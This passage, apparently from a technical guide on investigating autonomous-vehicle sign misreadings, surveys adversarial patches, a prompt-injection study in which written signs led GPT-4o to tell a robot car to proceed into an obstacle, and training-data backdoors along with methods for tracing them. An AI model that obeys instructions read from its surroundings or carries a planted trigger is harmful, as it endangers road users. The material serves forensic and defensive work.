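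If a car keeps a sign in memory for a minute, a recording that starts ten seconds before the car brakes may not show the sign, and the braking will look inexplicable. Engineers replaying the failure need a recording that starts when the car first detected the sign, or a log of the signs in its memory.

### Newer systems, including models that read text

Better training may help classifiers read altered traffic signs correctly. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which researchers attached printed patches to a real 35 mph sign, photographed it from four distances and gave each photograph to four types of classifier. The classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 with the researchers' new training method. This is promising, but the 16 cases come from four photographs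 of one sign, all taken from less than five metres away, a distance a car covers in about a third of a second at 30 mph.

Some newer driving systems have no separate sign reader, and attackers can try to influence their driving directly. In *Off the Rails* (2026), researchers added patches to recorded drives and measured the effect on three end-to-end planners. The patches lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%, but it did much worse when they altered its images digitally. The researchers attribute the small drop to the restrictions on a physical patch and warn against concluding that the planner is robust in general.

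Vision-language models, another new approach, combine an image network with a language model so they can describe a scene in words and choose an action. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, argue that older physical attacks are hard to transfer to these systems because those attacks target low-level perception. Attacks designed for vision-language models may transfer more easily between them. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three models in the CARLA simulator by placing patterned patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard. Patches designed on one model kept 73% to 91% of their effectiveness on another. They influenced the model's output in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames, so smoothing over brief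 errors would not have removed the effect.

These percentages are far higher than the 6.67% on production cars, but they measure something different. Fernandez and colleagues divided each patch's success rate on a new model by its success rate on the original one, while the 6.67% is a plain success rate. They also tested entirely in simulation, without printing errors or a real camera, and all three models were open-source research systems. Two of the models had similar image networks, which the researchers think helped patches transfer between them. The attacks that Wang and colleagues tested had also often transferred between research models in the original papers, but most of that success disappeared on real cars.

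A vision-language model can also read words in the scene, so an attacker may be able to influence it with an ordinary written message. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DriveLM, a research driving system that asks a model a series of questions about its camera images. The researchers added a sign with a misleading instruction and counted how often the system chose the action the attacker wanted. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, it did so in 81.9% of images not used to design the sign, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL, an open model, the rate was 51.3%, but it was already 33.1% without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

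They then tested printed signs with a small robot car while another robot blocked its way. GPT-4o instructed the car to proceed in 88% to 93% of tests with a sign and 4% of tests without one. For InternVL, the rates were 42% to 54% with a sign and 17% without one. In one example, GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision but interpreted the sign's instruction to mean that it was safe.

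In that example, the model perceived the obstacle correctly but mistakenly treated the words on a sign as a reliable instruction. People can recognise such a message more easily than a pattern of stickers because they can read it in the camera footage.

Neither model was controlling a production car, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these success rates may not apply to newer models. The results do show that a system with a language model needs to be tested for whether words in the scene can change its driving decision when they should not, which older sign readers did not need.

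### Has an altered sign caused a crash?

None of these studies reports a road crash that an official investigation attributed to an adversarial alteration. The official findings on the Ford, Tesla, Cruise and Waymo cases concern other problems. When McAfee published its test, it said a harmful attack was feasible but called the work "highly academic at this time". It also said the issue was not a serious risk to motorists, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020).

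An altered sign could still have caused a crash without being identified as the cause, since the sign may be gone before anyone examines it and investigators may record only that the car was speeding. But attackers also have easier options, such as removing a stop sign, which takes no knowledge of neural networks and endangers human drivers too.

Investigators therefore have little basis for estimating how often alterations cause failures on the road. In a particular case, the most useful evidence comes from testing the same car, with the same software, on the preserved sign with and without the alteration. If the alteration changes the reading, it was the triggering condition, whether or not anyone meant it to fool a car.

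## Telling a deliberate alteration from damage, wear and ordinary error

An attacker, a vandal or the weather can leave a mark that makes a car misread a sign. Investigators need to find out separately whether the sign was altered, whether the alteration caused the misreading, and whether somebody designed it to do so.

| What happened | Altered? | Caused the misreading? | Designed to fool a car? |
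|---|---|---|---|
| Tape left over from a poster makes a 3 look like an 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A vandal sprays his name across a stop sign, and a car fails to detect it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone attaches a computed pattern, but the car misreads the sign because of glare | Yes | No | Yes |
| A computed pattern makes a car read 30 as 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row is a realistic case, because 28 of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tested on production cars had no effect.

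### Examining the sign and the camera

A standard list of defects helps investigators notice the less obvious ones when they photograph and measure the marks on the sign. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) has separate categories for graffiti, fading, dents, warping, stickers, branches and water droplets. It also covers retroreflectivity, which is how well a sign reflects headlight beams back towards the car. A worn sign can be too dark to read at night even if it looks normal at noon.

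The framework describes graffiti as having a "strong effect of malicious defacement", which includes a motive in the description. Investigators do better to write "black paint over the upper half" and consider the motive later.

A clean sign doesn't rule out an alteration. *The Outline of Deception* notes that attacks using light are temporary and leave no trace. The only evidence of one may be in the car's raw camera frames. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) list laser beams, shadows, projections and reflected light, and say that such attacks typically need controlled lighting or dim surroundings. If the frames show a shadow across the sign, a nearby pole or tree is a more likely source than an attacker. Investigators can return at the same time on the next clear day to see whether the shadow is there again.

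The mark may also be on the camera. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) describes a small see-through pattern for a camera's lens. It reports that in a test with a webcam pointed at a screen, the detector missed 42.27% of stop signs but still found nearly 80% of other objects, so the camera would have seemed to be working. Investigators can identify such a mark from the footage because it stays in the same part of the frame, while a mark on the sign moves and grows with the sign.

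### Restoring the sign

Testing the car on the sign with and without the tape requires peeling the tape off, which damages the evidence. Investigators should instead copy the sign from their measurements and test the car on the copy.

The light may change between drives, so one drive with the tape and one without are not enough. Ten drives in random order, five with the tape and five without, are a better test. If the car misreads the sign on all five drives with the tape and on none of the others, chance is an unlikely explanation. There are 252 ways to choose five drives out of ten, so five misreadings unrelated to the tape would have a 1 in 252 chance of falling on exactly those drives.

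Investigators then repeat the comparison at different distances, angles and times of day. A mark that changes the reading only at 10 metres can't explain why the car misread the sign at 20. They should also restore only one thing at a time. If someone removes the tape and washes the sign before retesting, either change could explain an improvement. If the car still misreads the sign after the tape is removed, they should check for leftover glue or a darker strip where the tape protected the paint from the sun.

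If the sign or the car is no longer available, engineers can edit the tape out of the recorded frames and replay them. However, the edit can itself affect the network. A smooth patch looks artificial in a grainy image, and an image generator may draw a cleaner 3 than the real sign had. The engineers should therefore compare several versions of the same frames:

- the original frames, with the tape
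- the frames with the tape edited out
- the original frames with an equal area edited elsewhere on the sign, leaving the tape in place
- frames from before the tape appeared, if any exist, with the tape edited in

If the tape caused the misreading, the network should read the second version correctly and misread the first, third and fourth. If it reads the third correctly, the editing is affecting the result and the experiment provides little evidence about the tape.

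### Trying other marks and other models

Restoration can show that a mark caused the misreading, but not whether the mark was specially designed. To test for design, engineers replace the mark with random ones of the same size, position and contrast.

*Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) compares a printed pattern with random pixels of the same size and shape. The researchers put the pattern on the bonnets of two remote-controlled toy cars to make a detector label them as something else. It succeeded 95.9% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the random pixels. The pattern's success rate fell to 72.6% when they shrank it and to 83% when they moved it to the boot, so a control mark of a different size or in a different place would not have been a fair comparison.

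The test with random pixels checked only the effect of the mark's pattern. Investigators should also move the original mark to other places on the sign, because the failure may depend on its position. For a plain strip of black tape, moving it is the only useful test, since rearranging its parts produces the same black strip.

A plain mark can be deliberate. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes a computer search for places where plain black or white rectangular stickers would make a research classifier misread signs. The search almost always found a place where one or two stickers worked on any of the signs. Some of the stickers were half the sign's width and half its height, and errors are not surprising when a sticker covers a quarter of the sign.

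Suppose investigators try a strip of tape in 100 random positions, one at a time, on a copy of the sign, and the car misreads the sign in four of those trials. The original position is then unusual, but that doesn't mean somebody chose it. Investigators are examining this sign only because the car misread it. If a city has 1,000 signs with stray tape on them, about 40 will have it in a position where the car would misread the sign.

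Engineers can also show the marked sign to other models. This table gives the main results of all these tests:

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The car reads the sign correctly without the mark and misreads it with the mark | The mark caused the misreading | The light changed, or someone cleaned the sign as well |
| Removing the mark makes no difference | Something else caused the misreading | Traces of the mark remain |
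| Random marks in the same place work equally well | The mark works by covering part of the sign | Somebody searched for that place |
| Random marks in the same place rarely work | The pattern matters | The random marks had less contrast |
| Several unrelated models make the same error | The mark hides something that most models need | Somebody designed a pattern that transfers well |
| Only the car's own model makes the error | The mark exploits a weakness specific to that model, perhaps by design | The other models had more damaged signs in their training data |

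### Damage that works like an attack

Irshad and colleagues tried to make deliberate alterations to signs look like natural damage. They trained an image generator on photographs of clean and damaged signs until it could add realistic cracks, rust, peeling paint and dirt. The generator represents each style of damage as a list of numbers, which they adjusted step by step to reduce a classifier's confidence in the correct answer while keeping the damage realistic. They report that this fooled classifiers in both digital images and physical tests.

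Training on these images also made a classifier better at reading signs with real damage. This suggests that designed damage and ordinary wear trigger some of the same weaknesses, which is a reason not to infer intent from a sign's appearance.

How quickly the damage appeared is more informative. Irshad and colleagues rate their damage as developing continuously, like real wear. But an attacker who wanted a particular pattern of rust would presumably have to paint or print it, so it would appear all at once. Images from other cars may show whether the rust spread gradually or appeared suddenly.

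*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes an attack that enlarges a snow-like patch on a sign until the classifier misidentifies it. Enough snow would hide any sign, so the attack's success is weak evidence of a special vulnerability. A more useful measure is how much of the sign the designed patch must cover to cause an error, compared with randomly placed snow.

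Engineers can measure how well a sign reader handles random damage. *Data Augmentation for Occlusion-Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning* tested four networks on 11 types of German speed-limit sign with random parts covered. Adding partly covered signs to the training data improved one network's accuracy by 17% when 61% to 70% of the sign was hidden. An investigator could run the same kind of test on the software from the car. If the software fails half the time when random marks cover 20% of a sign, graffiti of that size could have caused the misreading without being designed to.

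### Evidence of intent

Laboratory tests can show that a mark is unusually effective at causing perception errors, but evidence that somebody meant to fool a car usually has to come from elsewhere. Investigators can check nearby signs for the same mark. Identical printed patterns on five stop signs would be hard to explain as wear, while matching scraps of tape on neighbouring lamp posts would point to an old poster. Investigators can also compare the mark with published attack patterns. A close match to a complicated pattern is strong evidence of design, though a plain strip of tape will match some published pattern by accident.

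Witnesses, security cameras and messages may identify the person responsible, but investigators need separate evidence of the motive. Someone who put a sticker on a sign as a joke altered it deliberately but may never have thought about driving software.

A repeated wrong answer isn't reliable evidence of targeting, because a model can be prone to one particular error even when the damage is random. When the stickers in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* fooled the classifier, its most common output was "pedestrian crossing", although the stickers were plain rectangles. The researchers couldn't explain why. Investigators should therefore find out which wrong answer a model tends to give before they infer that an attacker chose it.

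The chance that a misread sign was altered deliberately also depends on how common attacks are. In the example of the city with stray tape, the car misreads about 40 signs because of the tape. If an attacker had altered one more, a misread sign with tape on it would have only about a 1 in 41 chance of being the attacker's.

### Automatic detectors and consistency checks

Some software tries to recognise adversarial inputs automatically. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes a method that adds its own patches to the image. A "canary" is an object that the detector should find easily, so if the detector misses it, an adversarial patch may be interfering. A "woodpecker" is meant to disrupt an adversarial patch, so that the detector's output changes if one is present.

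The researchers tested both methods on 1,960 photographs of a person holding a printed adversarial patch and 1,960 of a person without one. The canary missed some attacks because the patch was too weak to affect it, and the woodpecker missed some because it failed to disrupt the patch. Sometimes one method detected an attack that the other missed, so it helps to use both. A complicated background could cause a false alarm.

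In that comparison, none of the photographs without an adversarial patch had a harmless patch in its place. The test therefore can't show how the software would respond to an ordinary sticker, which is the case that matters most to an investigator. Before relying on an alert about a marked sign, engineers should run the software on many signs with ordinary tape, dirt and graffiti.

False alarms are also a problem for a fleet. Even if a detector raised none on 1,960 clean photographs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.15%, by the rule of three. A fleet that passed a million signs a day could then have about 1,500 false alarms daily, probably far more than the number of real attacks.

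Detectors may also miss kinds of alteration that their developers didn't anticipate. Irshad and colleagues note that most physical attacks use a single type of pattern, such as shadows or patches, which makes them easier for a defence to learn to detect. A detector trained to recognise colourful patches may not react to an attack made to look like rust. An attacker who knows how a detector works can also design an attack to evade it. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (2020) therefore tests its detector against both a naive attack and an adaptive one. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) note that more powerful attacks routinely break new defences soon after the defences are released.

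*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, covers 115 papers on defences and classes only 33 as specific to autonomous systems. It judges defences partly on whether they can run in real time and cope with new threats. An investigator, though, has days to run a detector, so speed matters less than whether the detector can show which part of the image caused the alert.

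Another approach is to look for contradictions between frames, sensors or maps. Vassilev and colleagues measured the average confidence of five detectors as a simulated car approached a stop sign with altered contrast, texture and colour. In clear weather, the average fell from about 0.65 to 0.15, rose to 0.70 and fell again to 0.42 before settling at a high level about 8 metres from the sign. A check for sudden changes between frames would have caught these swings.

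Comparing frames would also have raised an alert in a real-world test where a person stood partly in front of an unaltered sign. As the car approached at 10 mph, average confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 around 10 metres from the sign. In a similar test at 25 mph, confidence stayed near zero from 39 metres to 19 metres and all five detectors agreed, so comparing frames or models would not have found anything wrong. These checks can show that perception is unstable, but they don't identify the reason.

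Lidar can confirm that a flat, eight-sided object is at the roadside, which helps when an alteration hides a stop sign from the camera. It helps much less when the camera reads a 30 sign as 80, because both signs have the same shape. Comparing the camera's reading with the speed limit on a map can catch that error, but the two will also differ when a road crew puts up a temporary limit. Investigators should count how often the camera and the map differ at ordinary signs before they treat a difference as evidence of an attack.

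### Backdoors planted in the training data

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses that a network already has. With a backdoor, an attacker creates the weakness by adding poisoned examples to the training data. In an example from Shan and colleagues, the attacker adds images of stop signs with yellow stickers and labels them as speed limits. The trained network classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes its normal tests, but it classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. In some versions of the attack, the attacker alters only the images and the labels are correct, so checking labels won't reveal the poisoned examples.

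To test for a backdoor, engineers can train several networks of the same design on data from a different, trusted source, then show the marked sign to these networks and the suspect one. If the mark makes the suspect network misread the sign almost every time and the clean networks hardly ever, the suspect network probably learned to associate the mark with the wrong label from its training data. If the mark makes all of them misread the sign, the error comes from a more general weakness.

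Engineers can also test the mark on other signs. A backdoor's mark often causes errors on many types of sign, whereas tape that makes a 3 look like an 8 should not cause a classifier to misread a stop sign. This test is less conclusive than the comparison with clean networks, because plain stickers can fool a classifier on many signs without any poisoning, and some backdoors respond to the mark only on particular images.

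The next step is to find the examples responsible. Scoring each training image separately works badly, because a backdoor depends on the combined effect of many images. When Shan and colleagues tried a standard method of this kind, it achieved less than 69% precision and recall on a small dataset, and on a large one it had not finished after 15 days. Their own method searches for a group of images:

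1. For each training image, calculate how the weights in the network's final layer would change if the network unlearned that image, meaning that it gave every class the same probability.
2. Divide the images into two groups according to those changes.
3. Make a copy of the network unlearn one group while keeping what it learned from the rest, and run the misread image through the copy.
4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original network, treat that group as innocent and discard it.
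5. Divide the remaining images again, and stop when no further group can be discarded.

The fourth step works because unpoisoned images contribute nothing to the backdoor, so unlearning them shouldn't weaken it. In tests on six kinds of attack, at least 98.4% of the images (or, in one test, malware files) that the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned ones. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

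The same method can distinguish a backdoor from other errors. If unlearning either of the first two groups weakens the wrong answer, the error depends on the training data as a whole, and the search stops. Shan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 adversarial inputs and 500 ordinary errors, and the method didn't mistake any of them for poisoning. This is encouraging, but none of the datasets consisted of traffic signs, and the adversarial inputs were digital changes, not tape or stickers on real objects. In the main tests of backdoors with false labels, a tenth of the training data was poisoned, which would be a lot for an attacker to insert into a carmaker's dataset.

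Driving data could also make the search harder, because road images usually include far more of some signs than others. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found that Shan's method did worse on unbalanced training data.

Jia and colleagues designed a method for federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send only changes in the weights to a central server. They score how much each participant's changes pushed the network towards the wrong answer on the misread image. An honest participant with many 80 signs could also get a high score, for training the network to output "80". They therefore calculate a second score, using a random image with the same label. An honest participant should score high on both, and an attacker only on the first. The server has to save copies of the network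 and the participants' changes during training for the method to work.

Newer methods include *UTrace* (2024), for collaborative training on private data, and the method in *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb et al., 2026), which groups images by their features. Engineers should test any feature-based method carefully, because Shan and colleagues describe an attack that makes poisoned and innocent images inseparable by the network's internal features, although their own method could still separate them.

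Finding the poisoned images doesn't prove who planted them. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a misreading that causes the search to implicate an innocent data supplier. They say that assigning blame requires reliable records of where each image came from, and that a person should confirm the result. The search can also correctly identify the images behind a misreading when nobody has tampered with the data. For example, if a road authority put yellow inventory stickers only on signs for a speed limit of 80, a network could learn to read any sign with a yellow sticker as 80, and the search might return the images of those stickered signs.

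## Separating causes that act together

When a car misreads a taped sign after a software update, an investigator may remove the tape from a copy of the sign, find that the car now reads it correctly, and conclude that the tape caused the misreading. A colleague may replay the taped sign through the previous software, also get the right reading, and blame the update. Both tests are sound and both causes are real, but the investigators have to test the causes in combination to learn how they relate.

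### What each explanation predicts

This table shows what investigators should expect from each test if a given explanation is true. "Either" means the explanation is compatible with both results.

| Test | Training data | Validation | Change after release | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the scene through the earlier version | Wrong, if both versions learned from similar data | Either | Right, if an update is responsible | Either |
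| Restore the altered object | Right, if the data lacked such alterations | Either | Right, if the alteration is new | Right |
| Try random marks of the same size | Wrong about as often | Either | Either | Wrong less often, if somebody designed the mark |
| Retrain with the missing cases | Right | Either | Either | Often right |
| Give the released version a fair test of the condition | Fails | Fails, despite passing the release tests | Fails, but the earlier version passes | Either |
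| Look for witnesses and matching marks nearby | Either | Either | Either | Evidence of a motive |

The validation column is almost empty because a gap in validation can exist alongside any of the other causes, so finding a gap is not evidence against them.

### Which tests to run first

Investigators should start with the tests that are quick and leave the evidence intact. A sensible order is:

1. Replay the failure on the version that was in the car. If the failure doesn't recur, the later results will be hard to interpret.
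2. Replay it through the earlier version. This is quick once the recording is ready, and it distinguishes a regression from an older weakness.
3. Test a copy of the object with and without the mark, on both versions.
4. Try random marks, but only if removing the original mark changed the reading.
5. Retrain the network. This takes longest, and engineers need the earlier results to know which images to add.

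Someone else can read the release-test records in the meantime, since that requires neither the car nor the sign.

Some combinations of results leave explanations tied:

| Results so far | What is still tied | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier version reads the marked sign correctly and the current one doesn't | The update alone, or the update and the mark together | Test the current version on a clean sign |
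| Both versions misread the marked sign and read the clean one correctly | Ordinary damage that the training data lacked, or a mark designed to fool the car | Try random marks, then retrain |
| Neither the earlier version nor a clean sign helps | A fault elsewhere, such as in the camera, or two causes that are each enough | Make both changes at once |
| Random marks work as well as the original, and retraining cures the failure | Stray tape, vandalism, or an attacker who didn't design the mark | Look for evidence outside the laboratory |

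### The taped sign, resolved

In the hypothetical taped-sign case, engineers drive the car past a copy of the sign 200 times in each of four conditions, in random order and in varied light. They count the camera's misreadings rather than changes in the speed limit the car uses, because the map could hide a misreading.

| | Clean sign | Taped sign | Effect of the tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 3 points |
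| New version | 4 of 200 (2%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 58 points |
| Effect of the update | 1 point | 56 points | |

On the old version, the tape raises the misreading rate from 1% to 4%. On a clean sign, the update raises it from 1% to 2%. If the two effects added up, the new version would misread the taped sign on 1 + 3 + 1 = 5% of passes. The actual rate is 60%, and the extra 55 percentage points are the interaction between the tape and the update. Multiplying the effects doesn't explain the result either, because 1% × 4 × 2 is only 8%.

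Most of the misreadings need both causes. The tape alone causes a misreading on at most 4% of passes, and the update alone on at most 2%. Even if all of those passes are among the 60% misread with both present, at least 54% of passes are misread only when the two are combined. That is at least 108 of the 120 misreadings.

These rates are uncertain because they come from a sample. For the taped sign, the 95% confidence interval is 53% to 67% with the new version and 2% to 8% with the old one. The standard error of the interaction is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/200 over the four conditions, where *p* is the misreading rate in each. This is 3.9 points, so the 95% interval for the interaction is about 47 to 63 points. The smaller effects are much less certain. On clean signs, the new version could be anything from 1.4 points better than the old one to 3.4 points worse.

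The calculation assumes that the passes are independent, but passes made on the same afternoon share the same light. If the engineers drove in sessions of ten passes, with a correlation of 0.1 within each session, the interval would be about 38% wider, and the interaction would still be at least 44 points. However, the 800 passes precisely measure the effect for only one sign, and other taped signs may give different results.

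The engineers then run two more sets of 200 passes. In the first, they put the same area of tape in random positions over the digits, and the new version misreads the sign 116 times (58%). In the second, they use the original tape, and a network retrained on taped signs misreads the sign 6 times (3%). They also find that the release test set contained no taped signs.

The results show that the update caused a regression. It barely changed accuracy on clean signs, so a manufacturer that monitored only average accuracy would probably have missed it. Because the old version misread the taped sign 4% of the time, the driver's uneventful commutes are weak evidence about when the tape went up. If the tape had been there for four weeks, the old version would have had a 44% chance of reading the sign correctly on all 20 weekday passes.

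Retraining reduced the misreadings from 120 to 6, which supports the training-data explanation, provided that adding the same number of clean signs doesn't help as much. But the old version also read the taped sign well, so investigators need to compare the two training sets. If the old set contained taped signs that the update removed, the update and training-data explanations describe the same change. If neither set contained any, something else in the update, such as a new network design, made the sign reader more sensitive to tape. In that case, retraining would still be a good repair, even though a change in the training data didn't cause the problem.

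The missing test is the escape point if the manufacturer would have held back a version that failed it. The test could have been small. If the new version does as badly on other taped signs as it did with random tape on this one, it has only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of reading all ten signs correctly in a ten-sign test. Whether the manufacturer should have thought to include taped signs depends on what it knew about damaged signs before the release.

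The tape was the triggering condition, but the engineers don't know whether anybody meant it to fool a car. Its original position produced only 2 percentage points more misreadings than random positions did (95% interval: 8 points fewer to 12 points more), so there is no sign that anybody searched for a position that works especially well on this car. But an attacker could have placed the tape without a search and caused about as many misreadings, or designed it for another car's software. The experiment can't distinguish stray tape from deliberately placed tape, because both would give the same 60% misreading rate.

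A car can react dangerously to something harmless. Feng and colleagues describe a Tesla that braked hard because Autopilot recognised a stop sign on a roadside billboard.

Another cause of the car's acceleration was the rule that gives the camera priority over the map. On most passes, the acceleration therefore required the tape, the new version's weakness and that rule.

### Jointly necessary causes and causes that each suffice

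Most of the misreadings require both the tape and the update, so removing either one prevents them. In other failures, each cause is enough on its own. For example, a car with a lens too dirty to read any sign may approach a sign too faded for any camera to read. The car won't be able to read the sign until someone both cleans the lens and replaces the sign.

| Causes | Remove one | Remove both |
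|---|---|---|
| Jointly necessary (tape and update) | No failure | No failure |
| Each sufficient (dirty lens and faded sign) | Failure | No failure |

If a failure required two causes together, investigators who test one change at a time will find both, and the typical mistake is to stop after the first successful test. If either cause was sufficient alone, this method will find neither, and the typical mistake is to rule out a cause because correcting it alone made no difference.

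Wang and colleagues found no jointly necessary faults in the software they studied and leave such faults as an "open challenge". Their finding holds for faults along a single path through the software, but some of their cases seem to involve jointly necessary faults on separate branches. In one Autoware failure, a neural network missed a cyclist beside a car, while a separate clustering module merged the cyclist with the car. The researchers treat these as two causal paths and say that fixing any one path may resolve such a failure. If fixing either path would have resolved this one, the cyclist disappeared only because both branches failed, and the two faults were jointly necessary.

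Backup sensors and detectors are meant to keep a single fault from causing a failure, so the failures that still occur are likely to involve more than one fault. Backups also make it easy for investigators to overlook a fault. Repairing one faulty component stops the failure, and the other may stay broken until the repaired one next makes a mistake.

### Why percentage shares of blame mislead

Managers and lawyers may want to know what percentage of a failure each cause accounts for. The taped-sign results support several incompatible answers.

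One approach is to remove each cause separately and measure the improvement. Removing the tape prevents 97% of the new version's misreadings, going back to the old version prevents 93%, and retraining prevents 95%. These figures add up to 285% because most of the misreadings are counted three times. Each figure correctly predicts what its repair would achieve, but it can't be used as that cause's share of the blame.

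If the starting point is instead the old version and a clean sign, adding only the tape raises the error rate by 3 points and adding only the update raises it by 1. The other 55 points of the 59-point rise appear only when both are present. The Shapley method used by Zhang and colleagues splits those 55 points equally, which attributes 52% of the rise to the tape and 48% to the update. Removing the tape would prevent nearly all the misreadings, though these percentages might suggest that it would prevent only about half.

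The shares also depend on how many causes the investigator lists. If two causes are both necessary, each gets half. Adding a third necessary cause, such as the rule that gives the camera priority, reduces each share to a third. The tape's share falls even though nothing about the tape has changed. A manufacturer could therefore make its own part look smaller by listing more outside factors.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the candidate causes can change independently. If the update included the change in training data, those two causes are not independent, and giving each a share would count one change twice.

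The share attributed to each cause depends on which cases are compared. If every sign in a town has tape on it, differences in accuracy between cars would come from their software. If every car in a fleet has the same software update, differences in accuracy between signs would come largely from the tape. The mechanism behind a misreading is the same in both groups, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a single misreading was due to the tape.

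### Published attempts in driving systems

Few researchers have tried to separate several causes of one failure in a driving system. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, say that researchers have paid "very little attention" to debugging compared with testing. They describe the existing work as fragmented, with methods spread across software engineering and artificial intelligence. One reason for the difficulty, they say, is that the software may run each module hundreds or thousands of times during a single drive, and each output can affect what the sensors record next.

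Wang and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. They injected either one fault or two into Autoware and compared IRCA with three other methods. The table shows recall, the share of the faulty modules that each method found:

| Method | One injected fault | Two injected faults |
|---|---|---|
| IRCA | 97.50% | 89.83% |
| DVCA, a binary search for the faulty module | 91.17% | 43.00% |
| AID, which assumes a single root cause | 91.33% | 47.67% |
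| RCD, which ranks possible causes | 85.36% | 50.25% |

The other methods worked well with one fault but found only about half of the faulty modules when there were two. DVCA stops searching once it finds what looks like the answer, and AID discards modules that it should keep. In three of the six groups of tests with two faults, every module AID reported was faulty, but it missed half of the faulty modules (100% precision, 50% recall). An investigator could easily mistake such a result for a complete diagnosis.

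IRCA did worst when both faults produced ghost obstacles, with a recall of 76%.

Feng and colleagues come closer to the taped-sign problem because they define a root cause as an object in the scene paired with a software setting. In their red-truck example, either removing the truck or raising the braking threshold prevented the stop, so both causes were necessary. When they raised the car's maximum speed as a comparison, the car still braked, so not just any change would have prevented the failure. Such searches can be slow because Apollo has over 1,100 settings.

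The simulated accident either always happens or never happens under a given set of conditions, so a few runs are enough to identify the pair of causes. For failures that happen only some of the time, investigators need to compare failure rates in all four conditions, as in the taped-sign experiment.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish four kinds of abnormal output: the source of the failure, the effect of an earlier fault, a compensating response by the software, and a coincidence. Hard braking after a late detection, for instance, is abnormal but may be the correct response. They acknowledge that HINT, which assumes a single main faulty module, may oversimplify failures that spread through several.

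All these methods look for causes inside the software or in the scene. None of them tests whether poor training data, weak validation, a change after release and deliberate manipulation contributed to the same failure. To test that, an investigator currently has to combine separate tests by hand.

### The dispute over root causes

Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to look for a root cause at all. One of the best known is Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who developed an alternative called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call the temptation to find a root cause "root cause seduction". Believing that an accident has a root cause gives investigators "an illusion of control". They usually settle on an operator's error or a technical failure and ignore management and the wider system. The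 organisation then fixes the symptom, leaves the process that produced it unchanged, and has the same accident again.

Sidney Dekker goes further in his handbook on human error, *The Field Guide* (2017), and denies that root or primary causes exist. He describes accidents as the result of several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". This fits most of the taped-sign misreadings well, but it doesn't fit the case of the dirty lens and the faded sign, where neither factor was necessary because either alone would have caused the failure.

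CAST treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first state what the system should have prevented, such as a car accelerating because it misread a sign. They then diagram each part of the system that should have helped prevent it, from the software to the regulator, and the instructions and feedback that pass between the parts. For each part, they record its responsibilities, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given the information available. Finally, they look for problems that affect several parts, such as missing feedback or a gradual loosening of safety checks.

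Applied to the taped sign, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Part of the system | Responsibility | Contribution | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit software | Use the correct limit | Accepted 80 although the map said 30 | Why did a large disagreement not trigger a check? |
| Training-data team | Cover the signs that cars will meet | Included too few taped signs | Did anyone tell the team how common damaged signs are? |
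| Release testers | Stop versions that are worse than the last | Had no taped signs in the test set | Do driver complaints lead to new tests? |
| Road authority | Keep signs legible | Left the tape in place | Can carmakers report damaged signs to it? |

The questions in the last column apply to more than tape. If testers never receive driver complaints, they will also miss problems with snow, stickers and new types of sign.

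A narrower analysis of the Cruise crash could end with engineers correcting the collision classification and the map label that led the taxi to move with a pedestrian underneath it. Koopman points out that the taxi moved almost instantly, before remote staff could assess the situation. A CAST analyst would ask why it could do so without a person's approval, because the next unusual collision may involve a different software error. The analyst would also examine how the company handled the aftermath. The investigation that Cruise commissioned criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and Cruise had not volunteered that its taxi dragged the pedestrian.

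The main reply to Leveson and Dekker is that engineers still need a specific change that prevents recurrence. A manufacturer whose cars misread taped signs has to decide whether to withdraw the update, retrain the network or give the map priority. A recommendation to improve communication between teams won't settle that choice, and engineers can't measure its effect in 200 passes as they can with retraining, which reduced the misreading rate from 60% to 3%. A broad analysis can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody has to act, although careful analysts avoid this by giving each recommendation an owner.

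Both sides have a good argument, and much of their disagreement disappears if a failure can have more than one root cause. Engineers can call something a root cause if they can change it and removing it would prevent this failure and others like it. The taped-sign failure then has several root causes, including the gap in the training data and the missing release test. Leveson's warning still applies to an investigation that stops after finding the first one.

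In the Waymo school-bus case, for example, the software fix couldn't prevent the later violation that began with a remote worker's wrong answer.

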